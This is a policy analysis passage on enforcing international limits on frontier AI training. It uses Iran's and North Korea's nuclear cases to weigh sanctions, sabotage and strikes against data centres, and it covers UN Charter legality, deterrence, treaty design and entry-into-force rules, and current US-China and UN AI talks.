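The Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work in 2006 and imposed sanctions when it refused, as Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. Over the next nine years, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000. But sanctions helped bring it to a deal in 2015. The Obama administration estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium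 to 60%, close to the 90% a bomb requires.

Sabotage had a smaller or shorter effect. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials believed it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, but some experts doubted this because Iran's production of enriched uranium soon recovered.

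In June 2025, Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, about six months longer, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. By May 2026, after two months of a second war, the estimate had not changed, partly because the new American attacks concentrated on conventional military targets.

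About 440 kg of highly enriched uranium probably survived, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. A former American intelligence analyst told Reuters that the uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. The delay may be longer than estimated, because Israel also killed leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN inspector, said that know-how can certainly be destroyed, even though knowledge can't be bombed.

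The strikes also left the world knowing much less about the programme. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily, but Iran has since kept them out of the bombed ones (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). European governments responded by reimposing the UN sanctions (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile of near-weapons grade*, 2025), but the inspectors still don't know where the uranium is. They also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear*, 2026).

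The 2015 deal and the 2025 strikes each left Iran about a year from a bomb, according to estimates that measure slightly different things. But under the deal, inspectors were present and could have warned other governments if Iran had started to build one.

### North Korea

In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear reactor, but North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul in response. A deal that year froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested its first bomb. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

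Sabotage seems to have failed too. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea, but couldn't get it into the right computers because the country was so isolated.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the "crippling sanctions" on North Korea as an example of how the world can treat a state that defies its rules. But the sanctions didn't disarm North Korea, though they may have slowed its nuclear programme and discouraged imitators. Neither effect would help much if one dangerous AI system were enough to cause a catastrophe.

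### Are data centres easier to stop?

A strike on a data centre could do more lasting damage than a strike on centrifuges. Iran can build its own centrifuges, but almost no holdout could replace 145,000 destroyed H100s if suppliers refused to sell it more. A site that large is also hard to hide, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think satellites can easily find undeclared data centres.

Satellites are much worse at showing what happens inside a building. They have photographed Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near one of Iran's enrichment sites, for years, and recent images show more traffic than ever. But the images can't confirm or rule out that the complex contains centrifuges, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026). A data centre that trains a forbidden model may also look just like one that runs a permitted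 chatbot.

A model's weights could survive a strike, as uranium did in Iran. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and one copy fits on a portable drive. A strike near the end of a training run could destroy every chip and still leave the holdout with an almost finished model.

The targets also get smaller as training needs less compute. Many ordinary data centres have the 290 H100s that a run of 10^24 FLOP needs. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects, but grant that smaller ones might involve only a few researchers and common hardware. If a holdout had 20 suitable sites and the coalition had an independent 90% chance of finding each, it would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of finding them all. To be safe, the coalition would have to attack computing across the whole country, which would not be a limited action.

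### Acting in time and hitting the right site

Sanctions that took as long as those on Iran would be far too slow to stop an AI training run. Nine years passed between the first UN sanctions on Iran and the 2015 nuclear deal, while DayOne's site in Malaysia could repeat Grok 4's training run in 25 days, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the site's chips. A coalition that waited for the run to start would have to use sabotage or force instead of sanctions. It could act while the site was still being built, but it would then be guessing what the owner intended to do.

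Such guesses can easily be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 large data centres operate outside the agreement and one is training a forbidden model. Intelligence agencies flag a forbidden site 95% of the time, but also flag 5% of the innocent ones, which is about ten sites. The chance that a flagged site is the forbidden one is then about

0.95 / (0.95 + 199 × 0.05) = 9%

If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the chance would rise to about 83%. A coalition that lost its inspectors, as the IAEA did in Iran, would have much less reason to trust its targeting.

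Iraq shows how badly the use of force can go. UN weapons inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing them, and didn't return for four years. Scher and colleagues cite that bombing as a precedent for their proposal. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

Political leaders may not wait for good evidence before using force. In November 2026 President Trump said that if strikes on Iran resumed, "we would absolutely hit Pickaxe Mountain". He also said the United States had seen no real activity there (Rai 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*).

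### Holdouts that can hit back

Iran responded to the 2026 attacks by choking off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the war had killed 23 American service members by late November. Iran also damaged commercial data centres in the Gulf. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right that nobody can protect an above-ground data centre from modern missiles, the coalition's own would be vulnerable too.

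Five of the ten possible hosts for frontier training have nuclear weapons: France, India, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom. A coalition is unlikely to bomb a data centre near Paris or Moscow. Air strikes would be more feasible against the other five hosts, but the coalition is less likely to need them there. Those countries depend heavily on the United States for chips, defence or both, so milder pressure would probably work.

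Covert sabotage is more plausible against a nuclear power, since such states already hack one another without going to war. This is the most convincing part of MAIM, but it depends on the target staying vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for deterrence over a race, warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. It also predicts that deterrence would slow AI development rather than halt it permanently.

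### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, but Article 51 allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept force against an imminent attack, but few accept it against a danger that might arise later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

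Training a model isn't an armed attack, which Article 51 of the UN Charter normally requires before a state can use force in self-defence. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would threaten every state so quickly that self-defence may require acting first. This stretches Article 51 well beyond its usual meaning, although the argument would be stronger for a government that expected an uncontrollable system within days than for one that feared a project years from completion. Sabotage that only spoils a training run might not count as force, but it could still violate the target's sovereignty.

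The members' promise to treat such actions as lawful doesn't make them lawful either, because a treaty can't take away the rights of a state that never joined it. The UN Charter also overrides any other treaty that conflicts with it.

The Security Council could make force lawful. It can authorise military action against any threat to the peace, even one without an armed attack, if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) vetoes it. An agreement led by the United States and China would have the support of two permanent members. But any permanent member could veto action against its own project or a friendly country's.

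Iran's case shows how much action by the UN Security Council depends on agreement among the great powers. They agreed to act in 2006. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Council again, but Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act. In November Russia, China and Iran declared that the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites had violated the UN Charter, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. The United States and Israel describe their war as self-defence.

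### Would the threat be enough?

Defenders of these plans reply that a coalition would seldom have to carry out a credible threat. Scher and colleagues spell out the use of force in their draft so that even a government that wrongly expects superintelligence to be beneficial will know that others would stop it.

Suppose a government would gain B from a successful project and lose L if the coalition stopped it, which happens with probability q. The threat deters the government only if

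q > B / (B + L)

If a holdout would gain 10 units by succeeding (B) and lose 2 by being stopped (L), the coalition must be at least 83% likely to stop it in order to deter it. If the holdout would lose 20 units, a 33% chance is enough. The limits in MIRI's draft make abuse less likely, but they also keep L small, because a holdout that gets caught loses its chips but keeps its territory and government. The draft therefore needs very good detection to deter a state that expects to gain a great deal from AI.

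Critics reply that the threat could start the war it is meant to prevent. A government that expects an attack has reason to hide its project, hurry, or acquire weapons that would deter the attackers. The strikes on Iran in June 2025 were over in less than two weeks, but a much larger war began eight months later. In July 2026 American intelligence analysts judged further strikes unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reports that by September the analysts thought Tehran better understood the limits of American pressure.

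Iran shows that a state can absorb repeated attacks by much stronger enemies without giving in. This doesn't refute deterrence, since when a threat works there is no war to study. A coalition that was sure an AI project would kill everyone might still accept the risk of war. But the holdout presumably wouldn't share that belief, or it would have stopped the project itself. It would therefore have good reason to treat a strike as ordinary aggression and fight back.

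## Should an agreement start small or wait for everyone?

Adding a government to an agreement that limits AI training extends the agreement's coverage, but that government may demand weaker limits in return for signing. Political scientists call this a trade-off between breadth and depth, where depth means how far members must depart from what they would have done anyway.

### Breadth against depth

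Suppose the United States and China would accept a cap of 10^25 FLOP on training runs, the other capable states would accept nothing below 10^27, and every member must have the same cap. A treaty that included everyone would set the cap at 10^27, twice the size of Grok 4's training run, so it would forbid nothing that any developer is known to have done. A treaty between only the United States and China would set the cap at 10^25, but the other states would face no limit. If training becomes dangerous at 10^26, neither treaty would rule out dangerous runs. But the smaller treaty would restrain the two states with most of the chips, and it would work if the others later accepted the same cap.

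In 1998, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the general argument for starting small. If the keenest states write the rules and admit only states willing to accept them, reluctant states cannot weaken the rules at the outset. The European Union grew roughly this way. It began with six states, and those that joined later had to adopt the existing body of law.

Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that the trade-off arises only if every member has the same obligations. If obligations can differ, a reluctant state can join on easier terms without loosening anyone else's. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits. This works less well for a cap on training, because one member allowed to reach 10^27 FLOP exposes everyone to a run of that size. An AI agreement could more safely vary what members pay, or how soon a country without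 large clusters must set up a regulator.

Scott Barrett has shown that many states each doing a little can achieve more than a few doing a lot. This applies to pollution, where efforts add up, but not to a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability. A cap above that level would not prevent the danger even if all 193 UN members obeyed it.

Starting small can also create holdouts. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it considered the treaty discriminatory for recognising only countries that had tested before 1967 as nuclear powers. If the United States and China were already running an AI agreement, other governments might object to it for similar reasons.

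The Montreal Protocol largely avoided the trade-off. Its original text required members only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but in 1990 a larger group of parties agreed to end it altogether. Members can also tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds all of them without new ratification. Without a similar rule, an AI agreement that started with loose limits would probably keep them, and better training methods would make them even looser in effect.

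### What it takes for a treaty to enter into force

A state usually has to ratify a treaty, not just sign it, to be bound by it. The treaty's text specifies which states, or how many, must ratify it before it enters into force.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Ratifications required | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | The US, the UK, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 1970 |
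| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption | 1989 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Any 65 states | 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | 44 named states | No |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 1998 | 55 states, including rich ones with 55% of that group's emissions | 2005 |

The 44 states on the test ban's list all took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a list that included India, Israel and Pakistan, because they didn't want to give up testing while those three remained free to test. India objected and blocked the text in the negotiating conference, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly instead.

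The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed states have ratified it. Thirty years after it opened for signature, nine of those ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The rule gave a veto to the states whose consent was hardest to get, and several of them can cite one another as a reason to wait.

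The test ban has still done some good. States have built most of its monitoring network, and between 1998 and 2025 only North Korea is known to have tested. But on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force. Lacking inspections would be a bigger loss for an AI agreement, because seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, while satellites can't show what a data centre is computing.

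An agreement that starts before everyone has joined may leave out important states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began without France and China, which already had nuclear weapons and didn't join until 1992. But starting early can also put pressure on hesitant states. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention days before it took effect, when further delay would have kept the United States off its governing council.

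### Would a list of compute-capable states fail too?

A list for AI might name the United States, China and the ten possible hosts for frontier training. If each had an independent 90% chance of ratifying, the chance that all twelve would ratify is 0.9¹², or about 28%. For the United States and China alone, it is 81%. The real chance for the longer list is probably lower, because it includes Russia as well as India, which has twice refused nuclear limits that it thought unfair.

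A requirement based on share of world compute, modelled on the Montreal Protocol's share of consumption, could let the treaty enter into force without China. The United States has about 72% of all AI compute, so it could meet a two-thirds requirement by itself and bring the treaty into force with ten small partners. Even an 80% requirement could be met without China, since the rest of the world has another 18%. Only a requirement above 90% would make China's ratification necessary, and it would also let any other group of countries with a tenth of the world's chips block the treaty. It would be simpler to require ratification by the United States, China and a set number of unnamed others, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with its three named states.

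Any longer list would also go out of date. A list drawn up in October 2023 would probably have left out Malaysia, which then had only old AI chips for rent but could now host a training run like Grok 4's. The test ban's list is hard to correct because its parties can amend the treaty only after it enters into force.

An agreement could avoid this by keeping two lists. A short, fixed list would determine when the treaty takes effect. A longer one, revised perhaps every six months, would name the states to recruit, help and watch, without giving them a veto.

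Governments would argue about who should maintain the list of each country's chips. The UN's scientific panel on AI has the broadest legitimacy, but its job is to assess research, and it can't require anyone to report their chips. A technical body run by the agreement's members could require reports only from those members. It would have to estimate everyone else's chips from satellite images, customs records and sales figures, as Epoch AI does now. If being listed led to restrictions on buying chips, governments would also have a reason to hide the ones they had.

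### Who would join first

MIRI's draft would start with the United States and China. Lennart Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the first signatories are China and the members of NATO. Of the supplier states, this group would include the Netherlands but not Taiwan or South Korea. Of the ten possible hosts, it would include only France and Britain.

Finke doesn't recommend stopping at a small membership. He expects signatories to press other states to join, and thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably join eventually. He assumes a smaller membership to check that his design would still work without them.

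Trager and colleagues would pursue both routes at once. They suggest a global summit, followed by six months to agree on the structure of an international organisation, with contributions from all UN members. Meanwhile, a smaller group could start and expand later. They call this group an "outside option" that may make the broad agreement easier to reach. Presumably this is because a state gains little by blocking the broad talks to win concessions if the others can go ahead without it. They proposed this in 2023, and no such organisation exists yet.

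### A holdout's effect on the exit clause

Holdouts can affect the terms of an agreement before they train anything. Finke imagines a holdout that was far behind but obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. This puts it roughly level with the members, who can't train anything larger. Without the limit, it would have had to catch up with a frontier that kept advancing.

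Members would want to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four. Finke therefore recommends letting a member withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in an earlier study.

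If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, he would leave out the exit clause, because states have used similar clauses controversially. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many governments still don't accept that North Korea legally left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So even one capable holdout gives members a reason to insist on an exit clause, which any of them could later use for other purposes.

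Members might still leave without the clause. International law lets a state leave a treaty, under narrow conditions, after a fundamental, unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks one likely case is when a non-party has a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

One of the two assumptions behind the four months is that members notice the construction when it begins. If they notice two months late, the outsider's site could be ready two months before they are free to respond. Finke adds that reliable chip monitoring would change the calculation, presumably because members would see the danger earlier.

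The other assumption is that the limit is high, at about as much compute as one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. Under MIRI's much lower limit, dozens of states could probably already do a run of the maximum size. If members could leave whenever there was a non-member that could do such a run, they could leave on the first day. A strict limit therefore needs either wider membership or narrower grounds for leaving than a loose one.

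Finke also proposes that the agreement end after five years, with a possible two-year extension, unless the parties agree on conditions for relaxing it. A new organisation would propose those conditions during the five years. The plan is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed states to study the ozone layer two years before the Montreal Protocol set any limits. But Finke wants limits on AI in force from the beginning, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. Waiting for more members would also let AI advance without limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention took four years to enter into force after it opened for signature, and if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls 81-fold in that time.

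### Two countries talking, and 193

The United States and China have begun talking about AI, but their talks cover much less than a limit on training. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the agreement, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

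The United States and China scheduled the next round of their dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The agreed purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, so even a very successful round would be several steps away from negotiating limits.

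Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent says they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement concerns how AI is used, so it would not stop either country from training any system.

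Holding the AI talks within the trade consultations gets senior officials to attend, but a trade dispute could interrupt the talks. China's foreign and commerce ministries have both objected to the American rule on rented compute. The two countries' tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, though Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

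The UN's talks include everyone but aim for even less. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 as a forum for discussion. It next meets on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). The organisers of a separate UN summit on AI safety in Barbados planned no negotiated outcome. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, says the framework the Secretary-General wants is neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

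Interest is growing. In Goldberg's interview *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI*, Gill says that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly this September, up from about 50 a year earlier. But the UN's longest-running effort on AI is discouraging. Goldberg writes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that a UN expert raised the problem of autonomous weapons in 2013, and that attempts to negotiate a binding treaty on them recently suffered another setback.

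### Is a binding agreement out of reach?

An international agreement to limit frontier AI is probably infeasible for now. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. Even a president who wanted a treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to Finke.

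Governments can change their positions quickly, however. Trump had long argued that regulating AI would help China win the race, but in November he announced that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails because, as NPR quotes him, the technology "may be too super". A serious accident could move both governments much further toward an agreement.

They could also restrain themselves without a treaty. The Soviet Union paused its nuclear tests in 1991 and the United States followed in 1992, four years before the test ban opened for signature. Both pauses lasted for decades. Matching pauses in the largest training runs would not need ratification or a list of states. But either government could end its pause without notice, and a secret training run would be much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.
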